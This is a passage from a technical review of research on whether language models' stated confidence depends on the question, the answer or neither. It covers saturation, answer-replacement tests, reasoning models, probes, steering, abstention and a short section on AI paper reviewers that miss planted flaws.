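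They also built an artificial reviewer that was guaranteed to react to flaws. It paraphrased the review of the original paper and, for a flawed version, added a comment about the flaw and lowered the score. The same analysis detected its reaction on all three measures. Its reactions to flawed and harmless versions differed on average by 1.70 times the standard deviation for harmless edits, compared with 0.13 for the best real reviewer.

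This confirms that the measures can register a flaw, but the artificial reviewer made that easier by adding one comment and keeping the rest of the review the same. A real reviewer writes a new review each time, so a single comment about a flaw could get lost among the other differences. Checking whether each review mentioned the planted flaw would be a more sensitive test.

Some of the planted flaws were also weak. Three researchers checked a sample and judged that about 90% of the edits made the paper less sound, but they often disagreed about this.

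The reviews changed a lot, but not in response to the flaws. After harmless edits, the original and new reviews shared only 27–57% of their combined points, depending on the reviewer. Dycke and Gurevych set the temperature to 0 for the reviewers that used general-purpose models, which limits random variation but may not remove it. Reviewing the unchanged papers a second time would show how much of the difference came from the edits.

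## Tests of whether stated confidence follows the question and the answer

Stated confidence can be constant, or it can change with the question but not with the answer being rated. Constant confidence is easier to detect, because the tester only has to ask many questions and see how much the number varies.

### Numbers near the top of the scale

Models can state high confidence in answers that contradict each other. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) cites a 2024 finding by Xiong and colleagues that a model might answer a question with 100% confidence and then, when asked again, give a different answer with 95% confidence.

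Cacioli (*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, 2026) gave 524 trivia questions to seven open chat models and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the stated confidences were 95 or higher, even though five of the models answered 59–76% of the questions correctly. Two models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, never stated a confidence below 50 in more than 500 answers.

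Confidence scores this concentrated can't rank answers well. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, states 95% confidence on 92 of them and lower confidence on the other eight. Even if all eight are wrong, the other 22 wrong answers are tied with the correct ones, so the AUROC (which measures discrimination) is (8 + 22/2)/30, or 0.63. The seven models had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.68.

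The few lower numbers partly followed the question's difficulty. When Cacioli averaged the seven models' confidence for each question, the average had a rank correlation of 0.50 with difficulty. The models' stated confidence therefore contained some information about the question, but any one model's confidence rarely showed it.

Cacioli also tried ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and accuracy in five of the models fell below 5%. In the prompt printed in the paper, Cacioli asks the model how likely "the answer above" is to be correct but never asks it for an answer. This may explain the low accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about verbal categories in general. The main result is limited too, because it comes from one short prompt, one dataset and small models.

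Constant high confidence is most misleading on questions that a model can't answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that on a difficult dataset, small models' stated confidence was 60–78 percentage points above their accuracy. Gemma 3 4B was right 15.7% of the time and had a calibration error (ECE) of 0.783, so its average stated confidence was about 94% if it was overconfident throughout. By the same calculation, its average token confidence was about 65%, so the token probabilities reflected more of the difficulty. On easier datasets, neither kind of confidence was consistently better calibrated.

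Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call this clustering *saturation*. They measure it by drawing pairs of answers and counting how often the two confidence values differ. With Qwen3-8B on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, a third of the pairs had identical values. About 24% of the wrong answers had the maximum confidence, so any cut-off that accepted some answers would also accept those. These figures come from *P(True)*, which asks the model whether an answer is correct and reads the probability of "yes". Saturation therefore also affects a token-based measure, but these figures don't cover the confidence numbers a model writes.

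### Six models and three short texts

Most of those results come from small models. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested GPT-4o and five models current in mid-2026. Three people aged 17, 28 and 45 had each answered "What is happiness? Are you happy?" in a few sentences. The models matched each text to its author's age and gender, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 for each match.

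| Model | Mean confidence | Standard deviation | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 67.7 | 7.0 | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.3 | 5.7 | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.4 | 12.6 | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 73.3 | 8.0 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 84.6 | 7.6 | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88.0 | 5.2 | +0.02 |

Confidence varied more with which model answered than with whether the answer was correct. Based on the figures in the table, the model accounts for about 60% of the variance across all 2,019 confidence ratings. Within any one model, correctness accounts for at most 7%. When the prompt included no background information, DeepSeek V4 got 23% of the matches right with a mean confidence of 88%, while Claude Fable 5 got 94% right with a mean confidence of 67%.

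This result is a poor basis for conclusions about other questions. Lee used three texts and one task, so the question hardly changed and a model had little reason to vary its confidence. A standard deviation of 5.2 under these conditions is weak evidence that DeepSeek V4's confidence would vary as little on a broad test. Lee also selected the texts because the youngest author had written the most formal one. A model that relied on cues that usually work would be confidently wrong about that text, and this alone could produce a negative correlation.

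The level of confidence also depended on how Lee asked for it. In another version of the task, the models divided 100% among the three possible authors of each text. DeepSeek V4's distributions had a mean entropy of 1.11 bits, so its top choice must have received about 73% or less on average. That choice was still correct only 18% of the time.

### The same question with a different answer

Confidence that varies between questions may still ignore the answer. To test this, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, kept the question the same and changed only the answer being rated. They used Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and proceeded as follows:

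1. Collect several answers to one question. For TriviaQA, they collected up to 30 answers generated by the model and removed duplicates. For MMLU and the logic test LogiQA, they used the four options.
2. Show the model the question with one of these answers, and ask for its confidence on a scale such as 0 to 9.
3. Record the probability of every value on the scale, not just the value the model would write.
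4. Repeat this for the other answers, then compare the probability distributions for every pair.

They compared distributions with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_c P(c)\ln\frac{P(c)}{M(c)}+\tfrac12\sum_c Q(c)\ln\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}.$$

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and ln 2 (about 0.69) if they have no values in common. For both models, the divergences were concentrated near zero, with a long tail of larger values. Seo and colleagues conclude that stated confidence is nearly independent of the answer.

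Even a good rater would produce some of the small divergences. Four options form six pairs, and three of those pairs contain two wrong answers, which may deserve the same low confidence. Seo and colleagues' threshold for "near zero", 0.1, is also high. If a model gives "9" a probability of 90% and "8" a probability of 10% for one answer, and 60% and 40% for another, the divergence is only 0.06, although the second answer clearly lowered the model's confidence. The measure also ignores the order of the scale, so a complete shift from "9" to "8" counts as much as a shift from "9" to "0".

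A second experiment avoids these problems. Seo and colleagues replaced the answer with meaningless padding tokens and asked the models for a confidence rating as before. Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA and Mistral 7B on LogiQA still put most of their probability on high ratings. Since their confidence stayed high with no answer to rate, it can't depend much on the answer in these cases.

The models' confidence didn't follow the question closely either. Gemma's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.53 on the three datasets, so its stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, even across different questions. This is closer to constant confidence than to confidence that depends on the question.

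### Training a model to use the answer

Seo and colleagues then trained the models on trivia questions, each paired with a correct answer and a wrong one. Let $D$ be the divergence between the confidence distributions for the two answers, and let $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ be the mean confidence in the correct and the wrong answer. Training minimised the sum of

$$\max(0,\,0.6-D),\qquad \max\bigl(0,\,1-(\mu_c-\mu_w)\bigr),\qquad |1-(\mu_c+\mu_w)|,$$

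and a fourth term that preserved the model's ability to answer. The first term makes the distributions differ. A model could satisfy it by being more confident in the wrong answer, so the second term rewards higher confidence in the correct one. The third pushes the two means towards a total of 1.

They compared the method with *ConfTuner*, which uses a version of the Brier score to align the confidence distribution with whether the answer is correct. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

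| Method | TriviaQA: ECE | AUROC | MMLU: ECE | AUROC | LogiQA: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.219 | 0.527 | 0.210 | 0.501 | 0.391 | 0.509 |
| ADVICE | 0.062 | 0.774 | 0.056 | 0.659 | 0.119 | 0.578 |
| ConfTuner | 0.057 | 0.827 | 0.110 | 0.757 | 0.184 | 0.714 |

ADVICE greatly improved both scores on TriviaQA, and its calibration held up better than ConfTuner's on the two datasets not used in training. When Seo and colleagues masked the answers again after training, the models' confidence dropped sharply, so it now depended on whether an answer was present. Simply telling Gemma to consider its answer had almost no effect, giving an AUROC of 0.539 on TriviaQA.

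Seo and colleagues take these results as evidence that ignoring the answer is the main cause of overconfidence. But ConfTuner did just as well on TriviaQA, though it wasn't designed to fix that problem, and it had a higher AUROC on all three datasets with both Gemma and Mistral. ConfTuner may also make confidence depend on the answer. Until someone tests this by masking the answers, we can't tell from the comparison whether ignoring the answer causes overconfidence or just occurs alongside it.

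### Robustness, stability and sensitivity in real models

Xia and colleagues, whose simulation showed how well answer-independent confidence can score, measured their three requirements in real models as follows:

- *Robustness* is 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence when the instructions are reworded but the answer means the same. They used ten wordings.
- *Stability* is 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence across answers with the same meaning. For each question, they sampled ten answers, had GPT-4o group them by meaning and used the largest group.
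- *Sensitivity* compares the largest group of answers, $L$, with the smallest, $S$. If $\Delta(A,B)$ is the average absolute difference in confidence between an answer from $A$ and one from $B$, sensitivity is the average over all questions of

$$\bigl|\Delta(L,S)-\Delta(L,L)\bigr|.$$

For example, suppose the largest group contains three answers with confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and the smallest contains one with 0.5. The average difference in confidence is 0.37 between the groups and 0.04 within the largest group, so the sensitivity is about 0.32.

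The table gives average results for five of the ten methods on two sets of factual questions, first SciQ and then PopQA. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a model's internal state as input.

| Method | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.99, 0.98 | 1.00, 0.98 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Token confidence | 0.94, 0.95 | 0.92, 0.94 | 0.17, 0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.95, 0.93 | 0.97, 0.94 | 0.18, 0.25 |
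| Probe at the end of the answer | 0.89, 0.92 | 0.92, 0.95 | 0.21, 0.10 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.98, 0.97 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |

A probe that reads the model's state before the answer exists must have zero sensitivity to the answer. The model states its confidence with the answer in its context, so stated confidence could depend on the answer, but its sensitivity was almost as low. It did predict correctness somewhat, with an AUROC of 0.64 on SciQ and 0.66 on PopQA. Together with the low sensitivity, this suggests that stated confidence depended mostly on the question.

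Sensitivity does not measure quality, because the formula ignores which group of answers gets the higher confidence. The random estimator in the simulation was as sensitive as P(True) on SciQ, but far less stable. High sensitivity is therefore encouraging only when stability is also high. Low sensitivity is not always a fault, since both groups may be wrong. Larger models did slightly better on these measures, though the trend varied by model family and method.

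### Answers that the tester supplies

Sampling produces only answers the model would give anyway. Kim and Kang instead chose the answers themselves, so they could compare a correct answer with a wrong one. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They placed each answer after the word "Guess:" in the model's reply and had the model write only the probability that the guess was correct.

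The models gave a correct answer just 5.6 percentage points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer, which was another model's mistake on the same question. The correct answer received higher confidence in 32% of pairs, equal confidence in 46% and lower confidence in 22%. Counting ties as half, the correct answer ranked higher 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The same models' confidence in their own answers had an average AUROC of 0.70 across different questions. Most of the useful information in the stated confidence was therefore about the question rather than the answer.

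Spelling had a larger effect than the 5.6-point difference above. On TriviaQA, confidence in a correct answer was 11.4 points higher when the answer appeared in the dataset's standard form than when it appeared as the first accepted alias. The gap was 15.2 points for pairs in which the two forms actually differed. The models were therefore oversensitive to a change in form (the spelling) and undersensitive to a change in content (replacing a correct answer with a wrong one). The comparison isn't exact, because the 5.6 points come from all four datasets and the spelling test used only TriviaQA.

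Familiarity is a likely reason for the spelling effect. The standard form matched the model's own correct answer in 77% of cases, and the alias matched it in 18%. When a model had got a question wrong, it also stated 4.4 points more confidence in its own wrong answer than in another model's wrong answer, and about as much as in the correct one. The prompt did not reveal who had written any of the answers.

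Average confidence fell to 18.3% when Kim and Kang supplied the correct answer to a different question. They used these answers only where none of the other models had made a mistake, so the questions were probably easy. Even so, the result shows that these models' confidence depends at least partly on the answer. It is lower when an answer doesn't fit the question at all, but differs little between the right answer and a plausible wrong one.

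### The model's answer or the user's

A model's stated confidence also depends on whose answer it appears to be rating. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) paired each MMLU question with each of its four options and showed every pair to six open models twice. The answer appeared once as the model's own earlier reply and once as part of the user's message.

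Stated confidence averaged 18.1 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35.4 for Qwen3 30B. It averaged 26.8 points when the models chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high" instead of a percentage. For GPT-5.2, the only commercial model tested, the difference was 11.2 points with percentages and 22.2 with phrases.

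An answer that a competent model chose freely is more likely to be right than one picked at random, so who gave an answer can be legitimate evidence. But the researchers had presented every option as the model's own answer, including the three wrong ones, so the apparent authorship revealed nothing about correctness. The two prompts also differed slightly in wording ("your answer" versus "the answer"), which may account for part of the gap.

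Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence, because this improved calibration. But only a quarter of the rated options were correct, so almost anything that lowered the models' confidence would have improved their calibration. The confidence values for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily in both versions of the prompt.

### Adding up the confidence in rival answers

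Only one of four options can be correct, so a model's confidence in all four should total 100%. A model that always states 75% confidence would total 300%. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment, the average total ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the answers appeared to be the model's own, and from 135% to 243% when they appeared to be the user's.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin applied the same check to questions without fixed options. They had Qwen3-8B generate several rival answers and rate each one separately with P(True), and they used another model to avoid counting answers with the same meaning twice. The sum of the ratings was higher on average for questions the model had answered wrongly. They suggest that when a model has little information about a subject, simply including a claim in the prompt makes the model more likely to accept it.

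Their remedy is to divide the confidence in an answer by the total for all the rivals whenever that total is more than 1. On TriviaQA, this raised the AUROC from 0.817 to 0.853 and lowered the ECE from 0.240 to 0.171. The correction improves comparisons between questions but does little to help choose among answers to the same question, because those answers share roughly the same total and dividing by it hardly changes their order. It was also less effective with written numbers. On a harder set of questions, GPT-4.1's corrected confidence had an AUROC of only 0.607.

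### Models that reason before they rate

The strongest evidence against static confidence comes from models that write out their reasoning first. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning versions built on the same underlying models. Across six datasets, the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons.

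Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain this. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 had a higher AUROC than its ordinary counterpart, GLM-4 (0.721 compared with 0.643), even though it answered fewer questions correctly (57% compared with 64%).

Reasoning also spread out the confidence ratings. On TriviaQA, the ordinary model Qwen2.5-32B put more than 80% of its ratings in the two bins centred on 85% and 95%. A reasoning model built on the same base used a wider range, although it rarely went below 55%. The reasoning model's ECE was 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the ordinary model, but its AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.782 compared with 0.769. Most of the improvement was therefore in the level of confidence, not in how well the ratings ranked the answers.

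Yoon and colleagues found an exception in multiple-choice questions. Some non-reasoning models stated 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options. When it wasn't, they picked the closest option and stated 85%. These two values were enough to give GLM-4 a higher AUROC than its reasoning counterpart in mathematics. Yoon and colleagues call this advantage unearned because the options supplied the clue. But a model has good reason to doubt its answer when that answer isn't among the options, so confidence that drops in that case does depend on the answer to some extent.

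Podolak and Verma varied the amount of reasoning in a single model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on 270 questions. They cut its reasoning off at a set length and added the word "Wait" to make it continue if it stopped too soon. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.56 with no reasoning to 0.80 with up to 500 tokens of reasoning. Average confidence stayed near 95% for correct answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones.

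On factual questions, 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, while accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%. The reasoning often mentioned other possible answers, and a separate model that read only this text could predict very similar confidence values. Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden sense of its own certainty and has to explore alternatives first. But the model may still have information about its certainty, since their results show only that it doesn't state it without reasoning. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) looks for this information in a model's internal activity.

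Both experiments measured confidence only in the answer the model had just given, so they can't separate question-level from answer-level confidence. Reasoning may reveal that a question is hard, or that a particular answer is doubtful. A tester could distinguish the two by keeping the reasoning and swapping the final answer for a plausible wrong one.

### Confidence when the evidence is irrelevant

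Stated confidence can also change with the text supplied alongside a question. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with no supporting text, with a relevant text, and with a text taken from another question. The table shows mean stated confidence, with accuracy in brackets. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model and dataset | No text | Relevant text | Irrelevant text |
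|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, SciQ | 85.1% (67.0%) | 94.3% (84.1%) | 71.4% (53.0%) |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 82.7% (84.6%) | 92.2% (87.9%) | 69.0% (69.8%) |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 74.0% (7.8%) | 99.8% (95.1%) | 76.5% (6.6%) |
| GPT-4o, SciQ | 92.5% (73.0%) | 98.6% (91.5%) | 86.1% (70.0%) |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 91.5% (94.0%) | 93.3% (96.0%) | 87.8% (93.5%) |
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 92.4% (24.0%) | 99.1% (97.0%) | 89.0% (19.5%) |

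Irrelevant text lowered confidence in five of the six rows. Kim and colleagues count this as a mistake because, in Bayesian reasoning, irrelevant evidence should leave a belief unchanged. But that rule applies to confidence in the same answer, and the text sometimes changed the answer. In one of their examples, a passage about a flat tyre leads a model to answer "tire" to a question about animal cells, with a confidence of 0.1. On SciQ and TriviaQA, GPT-3.5's confidence and accuracy both fell by about 14 points, so the lower confidence was appropriate.

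The results for mathematics were different. Without any supplied text, GPT-3.5 solved 7.8% of the problems and gave an average confidence of 74%. When Kim and colleagues supplied a misleading solution, accuracy fell to 2.3% but confidence rose to 93.1%. Confidence did change with the supplied material, but on these problems it seems to have depended on how complete the solution looked rather than whether it was correct.

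### Constant, question-level or answer-level

The experiments support different cases, partly because they tested different models and partly because some of the designs can't distinguish all three.

| Evidence | Case of confidence it supports |
|---|---|
| Cacioli, small models on trivia | Nearly constant, with a little question-level information |
| Lee, six models on three texts | A typical level for each model, but too few texts to establish that it is constant |
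| Seo and colleagues, before training | Nearly constant |
| Seo and colleagues, after training | Partly answer-level, since confidence falls when the answer is missing |
| Xia and colleagues, stated confidence | Mostly question-level |
| Kim and Kang, supplied answers | Mostly question-level, with an answer-level part that depends more on type and spelling than on correctness |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, two apparent authors | Not fully constant, but the change follows the apparent author and not correctness |
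| Yoon and colleagues and Podolak and Verma, reasoning models | At least question-level, possibly answer-level |
| Kim and colleagues, supporting texts | Not constant, since confidence changes with the supplied material, but no test of rival answers |

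## Evidence from inside the model

Comparing prompts with outputs can show that a model failed to respond to a change in the prompt, but not whether it represented that change internally. With open models, researchers can check this by examining the numbers the model computes before it produces its output. The model passes each token of the prompt through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for that token, called an *activation*. A token's activation can depend on earlier tokens in the prompt but not on later ones.

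A *linear probe* tests whether activations contain a piece of information. To find out whether they differ between answerable and unanswerable questions, a researcher records the activation $h$ for a few hundred questions of each kind, then fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w\cdot h+b$ is positive for one kind and negative for the other. If the same weights and constant also separate new questions, the activations contain the information in a simple form.

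A model may not use all the information in its activations. An *intervention* tests whether the model uses a piece of information by changing an activation while the model runs and watching the output. *Steering* adds a fixed direction to the activation, such as the average difference between high- and low-confidence cases. *Patching* copies in an activation from another run. *Ablation* replaces an activation with an average, which erases whatever was specific to the prompt.

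Probing and steering can give different results. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, probes could read Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence at places in the prompt where steering had no effect on it. A probe may also pick up something simpler than it seems to. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) trained probes on activations from before the model answered to predict whether ten sampled answers to a question would disagree. On factual questions, the probes usually worked as early as the first or second layer. But in 9 of 11 combinations of model and question set, a classifier that used only the words of the question did at least as well as these early probes.

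### A confidence signal just after the answer

A model could work out its stated confidence when asked for it, or it could form an estimate while answering and retrieve it later. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* tested these two possibilities, mainly on trivia questions. Each prompt contained, in order, a question, Gemma's own answer, a new line, instructions for rating confidence and a final colon. The activation at the new line cannot reflect the request for a rating, which comes later.

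Steering at the new line changed the rating, while steering one token later had no effect. When the researchers copied the new line's activation from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the rating fell even though the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged. Blocking the final colon from drawing directly on the question and answer had no more effect than a control. With a shorter prompt, blocking the colon from drawing on the new line changed about 21% of ratings. The model therefore seems to gather information from the answer, store it at the new line and retrieve it for the rating.

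A probe could predict about 75% of the variance in stated confidence ($R^2\approx0.75$) at the new line after the answer, but only about 20% at the last token before the answer. In a separate analysis, one layer at the new line explained 38% of the variance, while six measures of the answer's token probabilities explained 10%. The exact share is uncertain, but most of the signal appears only once there is an answer, and token probabilities account for little of it.

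The paper interprets the signal as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. The $R^2$ figures only weakly support this, because they measure how well activations predict the rating, which may itself be wrong. Gemma's ratings had some relation to the truth, with an AUROC of 0.71, but that figure comes from comparing different questions, each with the model's own answer.

### Replacing the model's answer

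*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the truth of an answer matters by replacing wrong answers with correct ones in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B. It measured each model's preference for high confidence as the average logit of six numbers from 70 to 99 minus the average logit of six numbers from 0 to 30. Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities.

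The researchers kept the cases in which the correct answer sharply lowered the model's preference for high numbers, then traced the drop to particular components. Most were in the middle and later layers, and largely the same ones appeared on three datasets. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, out of more than 500,000, removed 74–79% of the preference.

The researchers repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5-3B with other replacements. One example used a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, which the model had answered with "architect".

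| Replacement | Example | Change in preference for high confidence | Top ten components in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| Same meaning as the correct answer | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

All four replacements lowered the preference by a similar amount. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components respond to the answer the model has committed to, but hardly to whether that answer is correct.

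This conclusion is weaker because they had already discarded the cases in which the correct answer raised confidence. When they analysed those cases separately, the top ten components were all different from the first ten. The models may therefore have other components that do respond to the truth.

Steering the first set of components also improved calibration, but part of the improvement came from making confidence less informative. On one set of factual questions, moderate steering reduced Llama's ECE from 0.570 to 0.063 and its Brier score to 0.146. Ablating the components reduced ECE further, to 0.018, but gave a worse Brier score of 0.161. The answers were the same in both cases, so the uncertainty term of the Brier score was also the same. The score most likely worsened because resolution fell, which means that ablation had pushed confidence towards a constant.

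### Confidence and the decision to commit

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2, answered questions and rated their confidence. In a later step, they decided whether to show each answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 in AUROC on average. Token confidence did not predict either one reliably better than the other.

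Some difference is expected, because a model's decision can depend only on information the model has, while correctness depends on the facts. To allow for this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token confidence could predict. In the four models tested without extended reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Stated confidence is therefore not just a noisy version of token confidence. It could still be a systematically wrong estimate of correctness, since a model that overrates certain kinds of answer would also tend to commit to them.

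Gemma 4's activations showed the same pattern. Just after the answer, before any mention of the later decision, one probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.94 and another predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. At the end of the question, before the answer, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53. Steering along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often the model withheld its answer, so this information affected the model's behavior.

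### Is stated confidence independent of the answer?

These results partly conflict with Seo and colleagues' ADVICE experiments, in which some models' confidence stayed high after padding replaced the answer. When *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* replaced the answer's activations with averages, Gemma 3 27B's confidence rating fell to the lowest category. The models differ in size, and the two ways of removing the answer may not be equivalent. The Gemma test also used only questions where the model's confidence had been high. Testing one model with both methods would show which of these differences matters.

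The findings conflict less on whether stated confidence depends on correctness. A rating can depend heavily on the answer without depending much on whether it is true. Zhao and colleagues cite ADVICE as evidence that stated confidence is largely independent of the answer, but in their own replacement experiment, changing the answer removed most of the preference for high numbers. Whether the new answer was correct made little difference. Similarly, when Kim and Kang supplied answers, models stated more confidence in their own mistakes than in another model's.

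So the disagreement comes largely from using different measures. An $R^2$ of 0.75 for predicting the rating is compatible with an AUROC of 0.66 for predicting correctness. Neither measures whether the model would rate two answers to the same question differently.

Results also differ between models. Ghosh and colleagues tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found almost no correlation (−0.07) between confidence on a scale of 0 to 100 and the choice to answer or pass. This may not contradict Kumaran, because 13,121 of the 15,000 ratings were 90 or higher, which left too little variation to predict much. Larger models can have the same problem. Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of the questions in one benchmark, and Kumaran had to leave those ratings out of some of the analysis.

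### Using confidence to abstain

Other experiments tested whether confidence influences a model's decision to abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options, then repeated them with a fifth option for abstaining. Token confidence in the first round was a better predictor of whether the model would answer in the second than the question's difficulty or subject matter. A 10-percentage-point increase in confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 points.

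Kumaran and colleagues then steered Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. This large effect is hard to interpret because they constructed the steering direction by comparing cases in which the best answer beat the abstain option by a wide margin with cases in which it won narrowly. The direction may therefore represent a preference for answering over abstaining, not confidence in a particular answer. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but their measure of that shift includes the probability of the abstain option, so it has the same problem.

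The later experiment on Gemma 4 is better evidence because its direction came from confidence ratings that the model gave before it could withhold an answer.

The steering results also show that Gemma 3's abstentions were only weakly selective. Steering towards high confidence raised the share of questions it answered from 33.5% to 93%, while accuracy on those questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Correct answers rose from about 20% to 50% of all questions and wrong answers from 14% to 43%, so steering added nearly as many wrong answers as correct ones.

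### Unanswerable questions

Models often answer questions that have missing premises, although their activations can show that something is missing. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (October 2026), Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues tested six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. The unanswerable questions included maths problems without a necessary quantity, questions paired with a passage that did not contain the answer, and questions that nobody can answer. Probes that read the last token of the prompt separated answerable from unanswerable questions with average AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the model.

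A classifier based on the words in the prompt did far worse than the probes on maths problems and passages, so wording alone cannot explain the probes' results there. Two of the datasets contained pairs almost identical except for the missing information. Probes trained on one maths dataset also worked on the other, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.97. On questions that nobody can answer, the word classifier reached 0.94, so the probes may have relied on vocabulary there.

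The models made limited use of this information by default. Kamiński and colleagues counted a response as correct if the model declined an unanswerable question or gave the right answer to an answerable one. The four smaller models were correct 32–43% of the time. Letting a probe decide when to decline raised the figure to 52–61%, and a one-line instruction about abstaining raised it to 58–66%. The models could therefore act on missing information more often when prompted to, as Yang and Wang found with their impossible mechanics problems. But Kamiński's team ran no interventions, so the instruction may not work through the signal that the probes detect.

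Conversations were harder than single questions. When a user revealed the details of a task one message at a time, the models answered too early in 92–99% of conversations. Probes trained on single questions did not identify when a conversation contained enough information. Probes trained on conversations did, but no better than a classifier given only the user's words.

### Irrelevant details in physics problems

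Activations can also help predict when an irrelevant detail will affect a model. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) used 155 sets of four physics prompts. In one set, an object with a mass of 2 kg moves at 6 m/s, and the task is to find its kinetic energy. The four prompts differ only in the laboratory's floor area, which ranges from 10 to 80 m². For every set, a computer algebra program confirmed that the changed detail could not affect the correct answer.

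Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 J all four times, but the probability it gave to that answer fell by almost two-thirds between the smallest floor and the largest. The researchers called a set *sensitive* if the probability of the correct answer fell by at least 39% (0.5 on a natural log scale) from the first prompt to any of the others. A set can be sensitive even if the model answers every problem in it correctly. Qwen was sensitive on 50% of 140 sets and Llama 3.1 8B on 23%.

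The largest drops often occurred when an irrelevant number was close to the answer. In one problem with an answer of 6.928 N·m, the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of more than 20,000 when the prompt mentioned a separate system with a torque of 6.9 N·m. Some sets restated a quantity in other units, such as 0.2 kW for 200 W. Qwen was sensitive to this form change on all five sets tested, but five is too few for a reliable rate.

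A probe that read Qwen's activations before it answered predicted which sets were sensitive with an AUROC of 0.760. A classifier that used only the model's uncertainty about its next token reached 0.727, a difference well within the margin of error, so reading activations may not be necessary. A probe trained to predict whether Qwen would answer *correctly* reached 0.766, so the signal overlaps with difficulty. When Mishra and colleagues removed that overlap from the sensitivity probe's score, its AUROC fell only to 0.738. They could not establish that the probe works on areas of physics missing from its training data.

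They also disabled four of Qwen's *attention heads*, the components that move information between tokens. On 20 strongly sensitive sets, this changed the drop in probability by an average of 187% of its original size, compared with 2% for random changes of the same strength. A 100% change would have removed the drop, so at 187% the model became more confident when the irrelevant number changed, by 87% of the original amount. The heads carry information about the irrelevant number, but disabling them did not make the model ignore it. The same method had no reliable effect in the other two models.

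### A mathematical account of oversensitivity

Most explanations of prompt sensitivity concern particular models and tasks, but *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* offers a general one. It treats the part of a model above a given layer as a smooth function of the activation at that layer. Suppose two prompts with the same meaning produce activations $h_0$ and $h_1$, with a difference of $\Delta h=h_1-h_0$. If $g$ is the gradient of the log probability of the next token $y$ at $h_0$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

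$$\log p(y\mid h_1)-\log p(y\mid h_0)\approx g\cdot\Delta h.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the right-hand side is at most $\|g\|\,\|\Delta h\|$. If the approximation holds and this bound is close to zero, the two prompts give the token nearly the same probability.

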